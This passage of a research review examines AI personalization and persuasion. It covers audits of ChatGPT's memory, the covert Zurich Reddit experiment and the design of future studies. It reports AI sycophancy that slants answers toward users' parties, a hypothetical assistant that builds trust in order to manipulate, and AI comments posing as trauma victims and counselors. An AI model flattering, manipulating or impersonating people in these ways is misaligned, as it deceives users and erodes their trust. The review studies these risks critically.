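ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between an answer with memory and one without it could be chance. Having two answers in each setting lets the researchers subtract this ordinary variation:

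$$\text{added difference} = \text{mean gap}_{\text{on, off}} - \text{mean gap}_{\text{same setting}}$$

Memory widened the gap between two answers to the same question by 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This increase was 20% of the ordinary variation, so answers must already have differed by about 0.6 SD without memory.

This measure shows that memory changed the slant but doesn't show the direction. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. Answers with memory were at least a point closer to that party than answers without it in 19% of comparisons, and at least a point further away in 14%. In the other two thirds, the difference was less than a point.

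The shift was larger for some kinds of question. Democrats' answers moved most on voting advice (0.24 SD towards the Democrats), and Republicans' answers moved most on local news (0.31 SD towards the Republicans). The shift for Republicans across all questions was 0.08 SD, which was not statistically significant. Some of the larger shifts could be due to chance, because there were many comparisons across question types and parties.

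For Democratic users, memory also changed which candidate ChatGPT named first, a measure that didn't depend on the AI judges. ChatGPT named the Republican candidate first in 56% of answers without memory and 48% with it. The change for Republican users was small and not statistically clear. Memory made no substantial difference to the tone of the answers or the political lean of the websites they cited, so the slant seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasized.

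CITP repeated the audit about a week after the election, with 167 users in the same five states. The table compares the first audit's results with those of the second, which CITP reported in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026).

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 160 | 167 |
| Added difference in slant with memory | 0.12 SD (p < .001) | 0.16 SD (p < .001) |
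| Shift towards the user's party | 0.10 SD (p < .05) | 0.08 SD (p = .07) |
| Voting-advice answers that picked a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |

The two estimates of the shift towards the user's party are close enough to be compatible, although the second just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. CITP describes both sets of results as preliminary and says the numbers may change.

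The increase from 2 answers to 34 had little to do with memory. ChatGPT mostly named Democrats, and personalization made no substantial difference. Before the election, 78% of the answers to voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and none did afterwards. OpenAI's handling of election questions therefore probably affected these answers much more than ChatGPT's memory of the user did.

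Both audits measured answers but did not test whether reading them changed anyone's mind. A shift of less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale is also small compared with an AI arguing openly for one side. The audits may slightly understate the effect of personal information, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

### What users say in the conversation

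A Yale University study suggests that ChatGPT's answers depend much more on what people say at the time. In October 2026, roughly 2,500 participants from 35 states each used one of four chatbots, looking for information as they normally would. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic newspaper report, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations in which users had asked for a recommendation and shared their political views. Claude did so in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. When users didn't share their views, only Grok made recommendations with any regularity, in 14% of conversations.

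Surprisingly, ChatGPT recommended a candidate much more often here than in Princeton's first audit, where it did so in only 2 of 576 answers. Many of the audit's questions mentioned a priority, such as the cost of living, but each was a single message. The Yale participants could explain several positions and answer the chatbot's questions, which may explain the difference. OpenAI may also have changed how ChatGPT handled such questions as the election approached.

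The contrast somewhat supports the argument that conversation makes a profile redundant. ChatGPT could have inferred many users' politics from months of chats, yet it almost never recommended a candidate until people stated their views, after which it usually did. This may reflect OpenAI's rules more than what ChatGPT could infer. The Yale researchers also didn't assess whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, or whether people followed them.

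### When memory makes an assistant agree

The slant towards the user's own party could be a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Without memory, a model has to infer the user's views from the wording of the question. In memory-induced sycophancy, it draws on past conversations, and months of complaints about tariffs are a much better guide to what the user would like to hear on the subject.

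The Princeton audit fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the judges rated slant, not accuracy. Suppose one user imports furniture and another works at a steel plant. If both ask how tariffs have affected the country, an assistant might start with higher prices when answering the importer and with factory jobs when answering the steelworker. Both answers could be accurate and useful, but either would become sycophantic if the assistant left out important facts because the user wouldn't like them.

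In either case, memory moves the answers towards what people already think. Persuading someone of something new requires arguing against their existing views, as Kalla's covert chatbot had to do. Agreeing with users more closely does not make a product better at changing their minds. If anything, an operator who wanted to persuade users would first have to overcome this tendency.

Agreement can still affect opinion, but the usual experiments would have trouble detecting it. For example, a Democrat might support a policy at 70 on the 100-point scale. If a year of balanced answers would lower her support to 65, but slanted answers keep it at 70, the slanted answers make a five-point difference even though her opinion hasn't changed. To detect this, researchers would have to compare her with similar people whose assistants had no memory, over a much longer period than one conversation.

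The effect would also be easy to miss in population averages. If memory made Democrats slightly more Democratic and Republicans slightly more Republican, the two changes could cancel out. The audit's answers show a small version of this pattern. Memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans 0.19 SD apart, but in the follow-up the answers were not more partisan overall.

More worryingly, an assistant could agree with someone for months to win their trust and then use that trust to push a different view. The Princeton audit didn't test for this, and Kalla's covert chatbot argued against its users' views from the start. People might still trust the assistant when it disagrees with them because it has usually taken their side, but they might also notice the sudden change.

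### A memory built for persuasion

A system could instead use memory to record which arguments work on someone, as MERIT does when selling car insurance. Kirti and colleagues contrast this with ordinary memory systems, which store facts about a customer but don't track how persuadable the customer has become.

The 643 conversations created to test MERIT follow its 60 invented customers as they renew their policies between 2015 and 2025. Before some renewals, the customer has an accident, a change in income or another event that affects how they negotiate. This models long-term use better than a fixed profile does, because real people change and an assistant that relies on what it learned three years ago may be wrong.

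The weakness is in how the customers respond. Each customer combines a type, such as skeptical or budget-conscious, with a dominant personality trait and an income level. Because one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both judged the strategies and wrote most of the replies, the results could appear to confirm its own assumptions about people. If one of those assumptions is that anxious people respond to emotional appeals, Gemini will favor those appeals for an anxious customer, write a receptive reply and give the exchange a high score. A system trained on the results can closely match Gemini's assumptions without learning how anxious people actually respond.

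Kirti and colleagues had annotators write some of the customers' turns and postgraduate reviewers check every conversation for consistency with the customer's history. Three reviewers independently checked 15% of the conversations. These checks should catch a customer who forgets last year's accident or accepts an offer for no reason. But while reviewers can judge whether a cautious first-time buyer's reply is believable, they can't tell whether a real buyer would have renewed the policy.

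## How research ethics limits personalization in experiments

Companies can test whether an AI memory built for persuasion works by using it on their own customers, with little outside oversight. University researchers usually need approval first from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. The committee considers what participants will know, what could harm them and how much of their data the study needs. This review severely restricts secret personalization and personalization that exploits people's weaknesses. It places fewer limits on how much a model can know about an adult who has agreed to take part.

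### What ethics committees require

Informed consent, which means that people learn what a study involves before they agree to join and can leave later, still allows long studies of systems with memory. *MemUse* (2026) describes a four-month deployment in which 40 people had 1,872 sessions with a chatbot under seven memory conditions. But the participants had agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations, and were told to share only what they were comfortable making public. People who expect strangers to read their chats will probably not mention their debts or divorces, so the chatbot's history probably contained little of the private information that makes a commercial assistant's history so revealing.

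Researchers also have to practice data minimization, collecting no more personal data than they need. The rule is hard to apply when nobody can tell in advance which old conversations will matter. Researchers can argue that a study of large profiles needs that much data, so the rule makes such studies harder to justify but doesn't forbid them.

Researchers can also let participants remove personal details. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory, participants could hide parts of the answers, so the audit could have missed some of the strongest personalization, such as a mention of an illness that a user might have hidden. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested a tool that suggests such edits after an interview with a chatbot. The edited transcripts contained far less personal information, with no significant effect on data quality. In a persuasion experiment, however, the deleted detail could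 be the one that made an argument persuasive.

Ethics committees allow some deception. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to the procedures without knowing that the chatbot had a hidden incentive, which the researchers revealed at the end of the session. Wei and colleagues had approval to give a chatbot participants' heart rate and pupil size for two conversations and tell them only afterward. In the experiments with champion debaters, which also appear as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. But in all three projects, participants knew they were taking part in research.

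Researchers who deceive people normally have to debrief them afterwards, which means explaining what really happened and correcting any false claims. This makes lasting effects hard to study. Researchers who correct a false claim straight after the conversation can't measure how much of its effect would have lasted a month, but if they wait a month, participants may act on the claim in the meantime.

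Concern about risk also limits experiments. In a 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes a low-risk study as one that exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life. Researchers can reduce risk by keeping conversations short. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, lists time limits among its steps to minimize harm. But a time limit also prevents researchers from learning what many hours of persuasion would do.

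Some researchers also avoid upsetting topics. Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, tested GPT-4o on 271 German speakers. The model wrote arguments against each person's position on four issues, including nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. The researchers left out migration, military conflicts, emotional appeals and misinformation, and acknowledged that this may have reduced the effects. On a nine-point scale, agreement averaged 3.22 after generic messages, 3.05 after tailored ones and 2.95 after messages tailored to an inverted profile. The difference between tailored and generic messages was not significant.

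The restriction applied to every group, so it could have weakened all the messages without hiding a benefit from tailoring. It would hide a benefit only if tailoring works better with emotional appeals, for example because a model can work out what frightens a particular person. That is plausible, and exploiting those fears is also one of the more worrying uses of a detailed profile. But with only 271 people, the study could easily have missed a small benefit even without the restriction.

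Committees also protect people who are easier to harm or less able to refuse, such as children and people in a mental health crisis. Wei and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 40 through a university. A deployed assistant also talks to lonely teenagers and people who have just lost their jobs. If tailoring works best on people in distress, experiments on healthy volunteers will understate its effect.

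Still, committees permit more than these examples might suggest. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. MIT's committee classed the experiments as exempt. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. If that is acceptable, a committee should have little objection to a model reading a volunteer's chat history and then arguing for a higher pension age.

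### What European law adds

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religion, ethnicity, health, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers scientific research, but only where EU or national law provides for it, the processing is proportionate to its aim, and the researchers safeguard the data. National laws differ, so the research exception may be available in one country but not in another.

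The law covers even fairly modest profiles. Behl and Zarbock built theirs from people's views on taxes, traditional values and national sovereignty. They describe it as avoiding sensitive data, but these views are political opinions, so Article 9 would apply. Inferring such information instead of asking for it makes little difference, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data indirectly revealing sensitive facts also count as sensitive.

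In an ordinary experiment, explicit consent resolves most of the ethical problems with using personal information. Chat histories are harder because they also describe other people. A participant can consent to sharing her own diagnosis, but not her brother's. *MemUse* used a language model to find details that could identify participants or anyone they had mentioned, then checked and removed those details before releasing the data. This kept them from readers of the published data, but the chatbot had already received them.

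EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisers to label their ads, name the sponsor, and explain the logic of any targeting that uses personal data. It also forbids them from targeting online political ads by profiling people with data on religion, political opinions, or the other categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, even if those people consent. An experiment on paid volunteers probably isn't political advertising, because it isn't designed to influence a vote. But researchers who worked with a party to test its real online ads in the EU couldn't use such profiles.

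The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative AI techniques that materially distort people's behavior and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and a conversation about speed limits rarely would. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a chatbot built for one experiment is probably exempt, but an experiment inside a commercial product might not be.

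Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the same Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. A company couldn't lawfully hide this from European users, even in an experiment on its own product.

### When disclosure changes the result

Telling people about an experiment can change what the experiment measures. In July 2026, the researchers behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* randomly assigned their 1,500 British participants to one of three levels of disclosure. These are the average shifts towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale:

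| What participants saw | Shift |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made almost no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, realized that they had talked to an AI. Revealing the instructions cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure.

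A consent form that revealed as much could therefore halve the effect researchers are trying to measure. Ordinary consent forms reveal much less, so participants in most existing experiments are probably more like the first two groups. Every participant in this experiment knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, but the instructions still had a large additional effect.

The experiment can't separate the effect of learning which side the chatbot would take from the effect of reading that it had been instructed to hide its goal. The simpler warning in the conspiracy-belief study had no detectable effect. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general warnings and, in one study, a warning that also revealed the model's motives, and concludes that this kind of intervention offers some protection.

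For personalization, it matters whether disclosure weakens tailored and generic persuasion equally. Suppose that a generic conversation moves people by 10 points and a tailored one by 12. If disclosure halves both effects, the gain from tailoring falls from 2 points to 1. But if people become especially wary of arguments that seem personal, the tailored effect might fall by 60% while the generic effect falls by half:

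$$12 \times 0.4 - 10 \times 0.5 = 4.8 - 5 = -0.2 \text{ points}$$

The experiment would then suggest that tailoring slightly reduces persuasion, even though the same messages would have gained two points among people who didn't know they were tailored. No one has shown that this happens, and the warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested did not remove the advantage of targeted ads.

The effect of a consent form's disclosures may fade during a long study as participants get used to them or stop thinking about them. After several months, participants might behave more like ordinary users than people who read the form ten minutes before the conversation.

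### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published the best-known experiment conducted without meaningful consent. They changed the emotional tone of the posts in nearly 700,000 people's news feeds to see whether it affected what those people wrote, according to a blog post by the headset maker VIVE. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The effects were tiny, and few organizations other than a large platform could have run an experiment big enough to detect them. After criticism from academics, lawyers and politicians, Facebook admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way, Swissinfo reports.

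Companies have the data and users they need to study deep personalization, and they can assign people to conditions at random. But few people regard clicking "accept" on a long policy as agreeing to an experiment on their emotions.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had no platform of their own, so they used someone else's. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where people award a delta to a comment that changes their view. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

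1. A model removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system randomly assigned each remaining post to receive a generic, personalized or "community aligned" reply.
3. For a personalized reply, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
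5. An account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the post appeared.

The generic and personalized replies came from the same mix of models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
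| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025. After more than a month of exchanges, the moderators informed their users. Their post in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists AI comments presented as coming from a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the profiling model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, also contained the lie that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent.

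The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also pointed out that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. But in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Debriefing each participant wouldn't repair the harm described by Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell. She argues that the study damaged the forum itself, because users now have reason to wonder whether they are talking to bots.

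Ethics review failed to prevent the experiment. Ho (2025) reports that the university's committee reviewed it as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce polarization. According to 404 Media, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. In their post, the moderators add that the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without asking the committee again.

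The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying that the study "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee promised to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

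Hurst would consider waiving consent for a study like this one if the risk was low, no other method could answer the question, the knowledge was worth the risk, and participants later learned the truth and could withdraw their data. She thinks the false trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk. She would also have required the moderators' permission. That would have stopped this experiment, since the moderators, who have supported other research, say they would have refused.

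### Why the Reddit results are weak evidence

Personalized comments did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. With about 160 posts in each group, the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, so personalization could have helped quite a bit, hurt quite a bit or made no difference.

The experiment also used profiles not much deeper than those in the laboratory, although the researchers broke the rules on consent to make the test more realistic. The model read up to 100 of each user's old posts and comments, but reduced them to five guesses about much the same facts that laboratory participants enter on a form. The researchers didn't check the guesses with the users, so some were probably wrong.

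The comparison with humans is more striking but hard to interpret, because each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives before anyone saw it, while the human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who made little effort. The researchers checked that the speed of the AI's replies didn't explain its advantage.

More than half of the data is missing. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 that someone later deleted. If none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta and each group lost a similar share, the personalized success rate would have been

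$$0.18 \times \frac{478}{1061} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8% instead of 18%. That is still well above the human rate, so the missing posts don't easily explain the whole advantage. But they could easily change a comparison as close as the one between personalized and generic comments.

A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. A post's author may award one for a new consideration that leaves their opinion mostly unchanged, and the researchers didn't measure what people believed later. They also couldn't be certain that every author was human. Many comments relied on invented experience, so the success rates don't show what honest arguments would have achieved.

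Linch makes the best case for taking the results seriously anyway, arguing that illegitimate persuasion in the real world will also involve lying, so a test with lies is more realistic than one without them. Linch also notes that GPT-4o's arguments ranked around the 78th percentile when OpenAI's contractors rated them against human arguments from the same forum, while the Zurich system reached about the 98th percentile in live use. This could mean that offline tests understate AI persuasion. But the Zurich system chose the best of 16 replies from several models, and its percentile was based on deltas rather than contractors' ratings. Even if Linch is right about persuasion in general, the argument doesn't help establish how much personalization adds.

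Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. They had a language model label each comment:

- In 43% of comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own.
- In 46%, it referred to identities such as age, religion or nationality, which the researchers call identity targeting.
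- In 75%, it appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and in 65% to personal experience.
- In 93%, it disagreed with or corrected the author, and in 73% it also or instead conceded something.

The second figure doesn't measure personalization. One comment counted as targeting because it mentioned teenagers in general, not because the AI had inferred the post author's age. The released data also don't show which condition each comment came from, so no one can use them to check whether the personalized replies differed from the generic ones. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments used authority much more than human comments on the forum had in earlier studies, but they didn't compare the AI comments with human replies to the same posts.

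Even the size of the experiment is unclear. The draft counts 1,061 posts, the released comments come from 1,515 discussion threads, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The draft describes the experiment as still under way, which may explain part of the difference. Because the researchers withdrew the work before peer review, there is no final paper to settle such questions.

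### Ethics compared with other obstacles

The Reddit case makes ethics look like the main barrier to realistic research on personalization. For most of what laboratory experiments lack, it isn't.

| What experiments lack | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Long chat histories | Finding people willing to share them |
| Months of repeated contact | Cost |
| Records of what worked on a person and on similar users | Companies' control of the data |
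| Secret use of private information | Ethics and law |
| Emotional pressure on people in distress | Ethics and law |

Kalla's experiment on covert persuasion lasted eight weeks and included more than 3,000 people, so studies can be covert and long. But long studies are expensive, and the four-month deployment of a chatbot with memory had only 40 participants. Long studies also go out of date quickly, because a researcher who follows people for a year will publish results about a model that most users have stopped using.

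Company data is harder to obtain. People can export their own conversations and give them to a researcher, but they can't export what the company learned from millions of other users. Even if an ethics committee approves a study of the company's records, it can't make the company share them.

Ethics is what limits experiments in the last two rows, which include some of the most worrying uses of a deployed system. An ethics committee won't let researchers test how well an assistant could exploit a lonely person's grief. Null results from harmless experiments therefore can't rule out that such methods work. But they can count against the broader claim that a detailed profile makes ordinary arguments much more persuasive, because researchers can test that claim on consenting participants.

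### Permitted ways to study deep personalization

Donated chat histories are the most direct way to get real profiles. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analyzed complete ChatGPT exports from more than 1,200 people. Of these, 766 had at least one stored memory, with 12,112 memories in total, or about 16 each. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 users. Both projects studied what ChatGPT had stored, but a model could also use donated histories to write arguments for their donors.

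People who donate their chat data are probably less concerned about privacy than other users, and they can withhold some of that data. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants follow a questionnaire's instructions to upload their ChatGPT memory and report whether they plan to delete anything from it for reasons such as privacy. They then copy 13 questions into their own ChatGPT, which lets researchers study a real personalized product without the company's help. Researchers can also collect new conversations with consent. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that gathered two weeks of people's everyday chats with a model, which is much longer than one session but far short of a year.

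Researchers can reduce the problem that disclosure creates by getting participants' consent beforehand to withhold some details until the study ends. Participants might agree, for example, to use a chatbot for several weeks without being told which side it is on. This respects participants' choice better than the Reddit experiment did, but they may stay suspicious and look for the hidden purpose in every answer.

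Another compromise is to label the persuader without explaining each message. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) used Reddit accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots. The accounts didn't repeat this in each comment, and the paper acknowledges that some users may not have noticed it. Most people don't check a stranger's profile before replying, so in practice this is close to no disclosure.

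Experiments on harmless topics, such as a charity appeal or a choice between two holidays, get ethics approval more easily because they carry less risk than an argument about migration. They also let researchers observe what people do with real money. The results may not apply to politics, where tailoring messages has so far added little to their persuasiveness.

Simulated users remove most of the ethical problems and make very long interactions easier to run. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models with different political personas questioned ChatGPT and Grok to see whether the answers adapted to them. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) ran simulated users, played by Claude Sonnet 5, through up to 80 sessions with an assistant that had memory. In the later sessions, 53% of the assistant's replies mentioned something it remembered. The researchers could delete those mentions, leave the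 rest of the reply unchanged and generate the user's next message again. This clean comparison would be impossible with a person who had already read the original reply. These methods can show how a system uses a user's history, but they can't show whether it changes a human's mind.

Researchers can also analyze old public posts without contacting anyone, as Park and colleagues did. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned ethics review or something similar. Analyzing posts is much less intrusive than replying to them under a false identity, but researchers can't use old posts to test new messages.

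An experiment inside a company's own product could supply what the other methods lack, including users' long histories and records of what has worked on similar users. It would need users who had opted in and a review board that the company didn't control. Persuasion research has had outside review before. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, obtained approval from committees at Oxford and MIT and from a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In a company experiment, independent researchers would also need the right to publish whatever they found, since few companies would want to report that their assistant manipulates users effectively.

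## What experiment could decide the question

An experiment lasting several weeks could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would have a chatbot argue with people, using their real chat histories, and compare its persuasiveness with that of the same chatbot without the histories. The size of the gain they want to detect determines how many people they need and what they can conclude if they don't detect one.

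### What a null result excludes

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out the gains inside its confidence interval. For Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages, that interval extended to about +0.8 points.

That limit applies only to what they tested, which was a profile of at most nine facts and one short message. In the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used a few survey answers and a single conversation, the upper end of the interval was 0.64 points. Repeating those experiments with a million people would narrow the interval but would not measure the effect of a year of chat history.

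To compare two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\text{gain}^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\text{gain}^2}$$

people in each. Here $\sigma$ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final opinions that remains after adjusting for each person's starting opinion. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gain is the size entered in the formula. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 15 points, the numbers are:

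| True gain | People per group | Largest gain still plausible if the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 pp | About 19,000 | 0.3 pp |
| 1 pp | About 3,500 | 0.7 pp |
| 3.5 pp | About 290 | 2.5 pp |
| 5 pp | About 140 | 3.5 pp |

The residual is 15 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and starting and final opinions correlate at 0.8. The 25 and the 0.8 are assumptions, but the conversation experiments suggest a similar residual. They included about 91,000 persuasive conversations, and if half used personal information, the width of the published interval implies a residual of about 16 points. A residual of 16 would require every group to be about 14% larger.

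Detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes about 38,000 people split between two groups, nearly as many as the 42,357 who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Keeping that many people in a study for two months would be extremely expensive. But if deep personalization is as powerful as its critics fear, a modest study would be enough, because detecting a gain of 5 points takes only 280 people across both groups.

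A long study would need somewhat more people, because opinions drift and the starting answer predicts the final one less well. If the correlation between the two answers fell to 0.6, the residual standard deviation would be 20 points and each group would need about 250 people, which is still a small study for this field.

### Profile, contact and feedback

A factorial design varies several things at once and tests their combinations. Three matter here:

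- **Profile:** the model receives no profile, a short survey, the participant's own donated chat history, or another participant's history.
- **Contact:** the model argues with the participant once or eight times.
- **Feedback:** in half of the groups with eight conversations, the model also receives a record of which arguments it used and how the participant's opinion changed afterwards.

Groups that have only one conversation can't have feedback from earlier ones, so the design would have 12 groups instead of 16. An additional control group would discuss only neutral topics, as a baseline for measuring the persuasive effect.

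Every participant should fill in the survey and donate a history before random assignment, including those whose chatbot will receive neither. Otherwise the groups would differ in how willing people are to share their data. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this with a survey in *Tailored to you*, which reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial of personalized advice. All participants completed the same intake questionnaire, but only one group's chatbot received a summary of their answers.

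All participants would attend eight weekly sessions. Those assigned to a single persuasive conversation would have seven neutral chats first and the persuasive conversation in the last session. They would then be as familiar with the chatbot as everyone else, and all participants would answer the final questions equally soon after the last attempt to persuade them. In the repeated conversations without feedback, the model should still receive a list of the arguments it has used. Otherwise, feedback could seem to help only because the model without it kept repeating itself.

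The model, the set of topics and the length of replies should be the same in every group. Length matters because a model with more information about someone may write more, and longer replies can include more checkable claims. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, three extra claims would add 0.9 points, twice the gain from personalization in the conversation experiments.

Researchers can't keep conversations the same across participants. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes two participants who receive the same opening from a chatbot but respond so differently that their conversations quickly diverge. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of talking to a particular system, not the effect of any one argument.

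### Why some people should get someone else's profile

An instruction to personalize can change a model's answers even when the model has nothing personal to use. In the first session of a study by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot had memory reported being less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary chatbot (0.35 SD lower), even though the memory was still empty. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from the personalization instructions, which the ordinary chatbot didn't have.

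People can also feel that a chatbot knows them when it doesn't. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its users. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of them, the relationship-seeking versions were rated 13.2 points more personalized on a 100-point scale.

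Giving some chatbots another person's history controls for both problems, because the instructions, the amount of text and the apparent interest in the user all stay the same. If a person's own history works better than both no history and someone else's, the benefit comes from the match. If both histories work equally well and better than none, the benefit comes from the instructions or the style. If a person's own history works better than someone else's but no better than none, the wrong history probably does harm, so a group without a history is still necessary to detect this.

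The other history should come from someone of the participant's age group, gender and party, so that the comparison isolates the effect of details that only a long history contains. The model should also avoid mentioning facts from the history, because participants matched with someone else's history would notice errors, such as a reference to a bad knee they don't have.

### What each view predicts

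The table gives the gain, in points, that each view implies over a chatbot with no profile or feedback after the same number of conversations. Supporters of these views haven't committed to numbers. One point is a reasonable ceiling for a small gain because no personalization method exceeded it in the conversation experiments. The 3.5-point figure is the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

| Profile | Conversations | If gains stay small | If laboratory profiles were too thin |
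|---|---|---|---|
| None | Eight, with feedback | Under 1 | Above 1, and growing |
| Survey | One | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Survey | Eight | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Survey | Eight, with feedback | Under 1 | Little more than feedback alone |
| Own history | One | Under 1 | Clearly more than the survey |
| Own history | Eight | Under 1 | More than after one conversation |
| Own history | Eight, with feedback | Under 1 | 3.5 or more |
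| Someone else's history | One or eight | About the same as own history | Zero or less |
| Someone else's history | Eight, with feedback | About the same as own history | No more than feedback alone |

There would be strong evidence against the small-gains view if personalizing with people's own histories produced a gain whose whole interval lay above one point, and if it also clearly worked better than personalizing with other people's histories. The bolder version of the thin-profile view would fail if the interval for the group with the richest data and feedback ended below 3.5 points.

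An intermediate result could be consistent with both views. With 300 people per group and a residual standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so an estimate of 2 points would be compatible with almost no gain or with a gain of more than 4 points. It would make sense to put 1,000 people in each of the two most important groups, which would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points. These are the groups that have eight conversations and feedback, one with their own history and one without.

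These gains would not test the view that laboratories overstate all persuasion, because every participant so far is paid to talk. Testing it requires two more groups who are not paid to talk, one whose assistant has no profile and one whose assistant has the participant's own history and feedback. Each week the assistant would offer to discuss the topic, and participants could decline without losing any money. If the view is right, the average effect on everyone who received the offers should be close to zero in both groups, however large it is among paid participants. If the unpaid groups moved even half as far as the paid ones, that would be strong evidence against the view.

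Hackenburg and colleagues write that the most important constraint on AI persuasion may be people's willingness to sustain such conversations outside a survey. The unpaid groups would also show whether using a profile makes people more likely to accept a conversation. Testing this takes more people if acceptance is rare. For example, detecting a rise from 1.7% to 3.4% takes about 1,350 people per group.

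### Actions as well as opinions

Participants who have talked to the same chatbot for eight weeks may work out which opinions they are expected to express. The experiment should therefore also measure their behavior, and ask for their opinions again a month later.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) linked each of eight issues to a real British petition and the organization behind it, which gives researchers a way to measure political action. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book and then decided whether to keep it or take $1. Participants whom the chatbot had steered towards sponsored books valued their choices at least as much as those who had chosen freely, so they had not accepted the books just to be polite.

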